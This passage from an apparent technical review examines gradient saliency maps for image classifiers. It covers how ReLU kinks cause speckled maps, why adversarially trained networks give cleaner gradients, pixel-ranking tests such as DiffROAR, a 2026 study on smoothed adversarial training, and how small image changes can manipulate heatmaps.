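where $S(\omega)$ is the strength of the patterns in the map that repeat at spatial frequency $\omega$. A map that changes a lot from pixel to pixel has a high EF. On Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and two sizes of photographs from ImageNet, the average EF rose as the activation function got closer to a true ReLU. They trained ten networks per setting with different random starting weights, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

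This is strong evidence that the network's kinks cause some of the speckle, because the method was always the plain gradient. They also link sharp changes in the network's function to fine detail in the map in theory. This link holds for images because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

They call the difference in EF between the original map and a smoothed one the "explanation gap", and treat it as a loss of faithfulness. They argue that SmoothGrad, LRP and methods that remove negative gradients, as the deconvnet does to get its sharp pictures, all explain a smoother substitute for the network. Using this measure means treating the plain gradient as the correct explanation. That is reasonable for questions about tiny changes, but someone who wants to know the effect of covering a pixel has no reason to treat every difference from the gradient as an error.

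### Gradients of adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training produces an even more visible change. At each step, the training program finds the small change $\delta$ to an image that increases the network's error the most, and then trains the network on the altered image:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta, y; \theta)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $\mathcal{L}$ is the error and $\Delta$ is the set of allowed changes. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compared networks trained with and without this procedure on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet. The gradients of the standard networks looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks followed the edges of objects. Tsipras and colleagues used the gradient of the error, not of a class score,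 and only scaled and clipped the maps for display.

They also describe an artificial task that shows how a scattered map can be entirely correct. One strong feature matches the label 95% of the time. There are also 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 in the label's direction. A single weak feature identifies the label only 51% of the time, but the average of all of them does so 99.9% of the time. A standard classifier can therefore do best by relying on the weak features, and its gradient is then spread thinly over all 10,000 and is zero for the strong one. A person would probably call that map useless, although it correctly shows which features the classifier uses.

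An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 against the label makes this classifier wrong nearly every time. Adversarial training pushes it to use the strong feature, which lowers its accuracy to 95% but gives a gradient map with one clear peak. If photographs resemble this example, the clean gradients of adversarially trained networks show that those networks learned something different, not that the noisy gradients of standard networks were mistaken.

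Tsipras and colleagues call their gradient experiments only exploratory, and *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) cautions that claims about robust networks matching human vision rest mostly on visualisations. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) found that clearer maps are a general property of very robust networks, not just a side effect of adversarial training. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compared networks' gradients with separate estimates of the direction that would make an image more typical of the data. The similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level and then fell.

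### Do the largest gradients mark useful pixels?

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, looked for evidence beyond the appearance of the maps. They ranked each image's pixels by the size of the gradient and made two new datasets, one that kept only the top $k$ percent of pixels and one that kept only the bottom $k$ percent. They then trained new networks on each and subtracted the accuracies:

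$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k\%) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k\%)$$

A random ranking gives zero on average. For standard residual networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the result was negative whenever $k$ was below 40%, so the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful than those with the smallest. Adversarially trained networks had positive results on all four datasets. One simple standard network, used for reading house numbers, also had a positive result.

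The comparison may make the robust networks look somewhat better than they are. If a map follows the edges of an object, the shape of the kept area could reveal the class to the new network, as Rong and colleagues found for removed areas.

Shah and colleagues built a dataset in which the part of each image that determines the class is known. Each image has two blocks, stacked in random order. The class is the digit in one block, a handwritten 0 or 1, and the other block contains a meaningless square pattern. The networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and setting the meaningless block to zero changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the gradient maps of standard networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

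When the digit was always in the top block, the standard networks' maps highlighted only that block. Shah and colleagues conclude that gradients "leak", highlighting places where the digit appears in other images. They prove this for a simplified dataset and a very wide network with one hidden layer. In that setting, the gradient can be equally large everywhere the signal might appear, and zero where it never does.

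This result concerns a different fault from random speckle, and it fits Samek and colleagues' explanation of the bright empty street next to the scooter. A standard network is sensitive to the meaningless block because adding digit-like strokes there would change the score. The gradient measures this sensitivity correctly, but blanking the block doesn't change the score, so the block is irrelevant by the score-drop definition.

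### Adversarial training with smoothed feature maps

In March 2026, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, combined adversarial training with smoothing inside the network. After the first convolutional or residual block, they blurred each feature map $A$ with a 3 by 3 Gaussian filter $\mathcal{G}_\sigma$, mixed the blurred maps with a learned 1 by 1 convolution, and added the result to the original:

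$$A + \text{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(\mathcal{G}_\sigma(A)\big)$$

They trained three networks on each of three datasets and tested the maps on 1,000 images that all three networks classified correctly. These are the results for plain gradient maps:

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Sparsity | Output instability | ROAD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Standard | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
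| | Adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| | Adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette | Standard | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| | Adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
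| | Adversarial, smoothed | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Sparsity is 0 if all pixels have equal values and approaches 1 if a single pixel has all the relevance. The ROAD score comes from Rong and colleagues' removal test, and higher is better. Output instability compares the change in the map with the change in the class scores for similar images, and lower is better.

Adversarial training concentrated the maps on fewer pixels for the first two datasets. It barely did so on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, but the training hardly worked there, since 12.2% accuracy under attack is little better than guessing. Adversarial training also made the maps change less when the researchers added random noise to the images, and smoothing reduced the change further.

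Bhusal and colleagues emphasise a trade-off because adversarial training made the output instability worse, and they say that smoothing restores stability. In the table, however, the networks smoothed with a Gaussian filter never do as well as the standard ones on this measure, and on CIFAR-10 this smoothing made practically no difference. A median filter did beat the standard network on Fashion-MNIST and ImageNette. The trade-off may come partly from the measure, which divides the change in the map by the change in the scores. Adversarial training is meant to keep the scores steady, so the ratio can rise even when the map changes less.

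Sixty-five graduate students with experience in computer vision then rated the maps without being told which network each came from. On a scale of 1 to 5, the average rating for whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision was 2.08 for standard training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. For trust, the ratings were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. In side-by-side comparisons, 58% found the smoothed network's map the most comprehensible, and 15% chose the standard network's.

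The students saw only images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the ROAD scores of the standard and smoothed networks differ by 0.01 and 0.04. The students' opinion of the maps therefore improved much more than the maps' measured ability to find important pixels. Even those small gains are uncertain, since ROAD scores depend on the network as well as the map. The study covers only convolutional networks, so its results may not extend to transformers.

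### Small changes that alter the heatmap

The same sharp changes in slope make heatmaps easy to disturb. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) altered 512 photographs so slightly that people couldn't see the difference and the predicted labels stayed the same. Even after random changes of 8 brightness levels per pixel, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels were still in the top 1,000. Two unrelated maps of a 224 by 224 pixel image would share about 2%. The random changes left the overall shape of the maps mostly intact, but deliberate ones could move the bright area, in one case from a truck to a cloud above it.

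Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made one photograph's heatmap resemble another's. For example, a picture of a dog got the heatmap of a cat. The class scores hardly changed. This worked for six methods, including guided backpropagation and LRP, so switching from the plain gradient to another method doesn't solve the problem.

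Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the gradient correctly gives the network's sensitivity at both images, and that the maps differ because the network itself is fragile. They are right about the derivative, which anyone can check by changing a pixel slightly. Their argument is less convincing as a defence of using the map as a guide to relevance. Pixels in a stored photograph change in whole brightness levels, so a slope that holds for less than one level doesn't describe any change someone could make to the file.

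Dombrowski and colleagues trace the fragility to curvature. All the images with the same class score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it leaves the score unchanged but turns the gradient. They replace the ReLU with the softplus function, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta z})$, which rounds off the kink more for smaller $\beta$. If $h$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, then for two nearby images $p$ and $p_0$ on the surface

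$$\lVert h(p) - h(p_0)\rVert \le \beta\, C\, d(p, p_0)$$

where $d$ is the distance along the surface and $C$ depends on the weights. Halving $\beta$ halves the limit on how much the map can change. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) also derives a limit for softplus networks, and argues that adversarial training can make gradients both less sensitive and more faithful.

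In the experiments, replacing ReLU with softplus when computing the map, with a low enough $\beta$, recovered the original heatmaps from manipulated images. An attacker who knew about the smoothing also had a much harder time manipulating the smoothed maps. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but needed 10 to 50 backward passes instead of one. For a network with a single ReLU unit, the two methods are equivalent if the noise has a particular bell-shaped distribution.

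They therefore share the drawback of explaining a network that isn't quite the one that made the prediction. Training a smoother network avoids this, because its plain gradient map describes the network in use. But the smoother network can be much less accurate than a standard one, by about 10 to 30 percentage points in Bhusal and colleagues' experiments.
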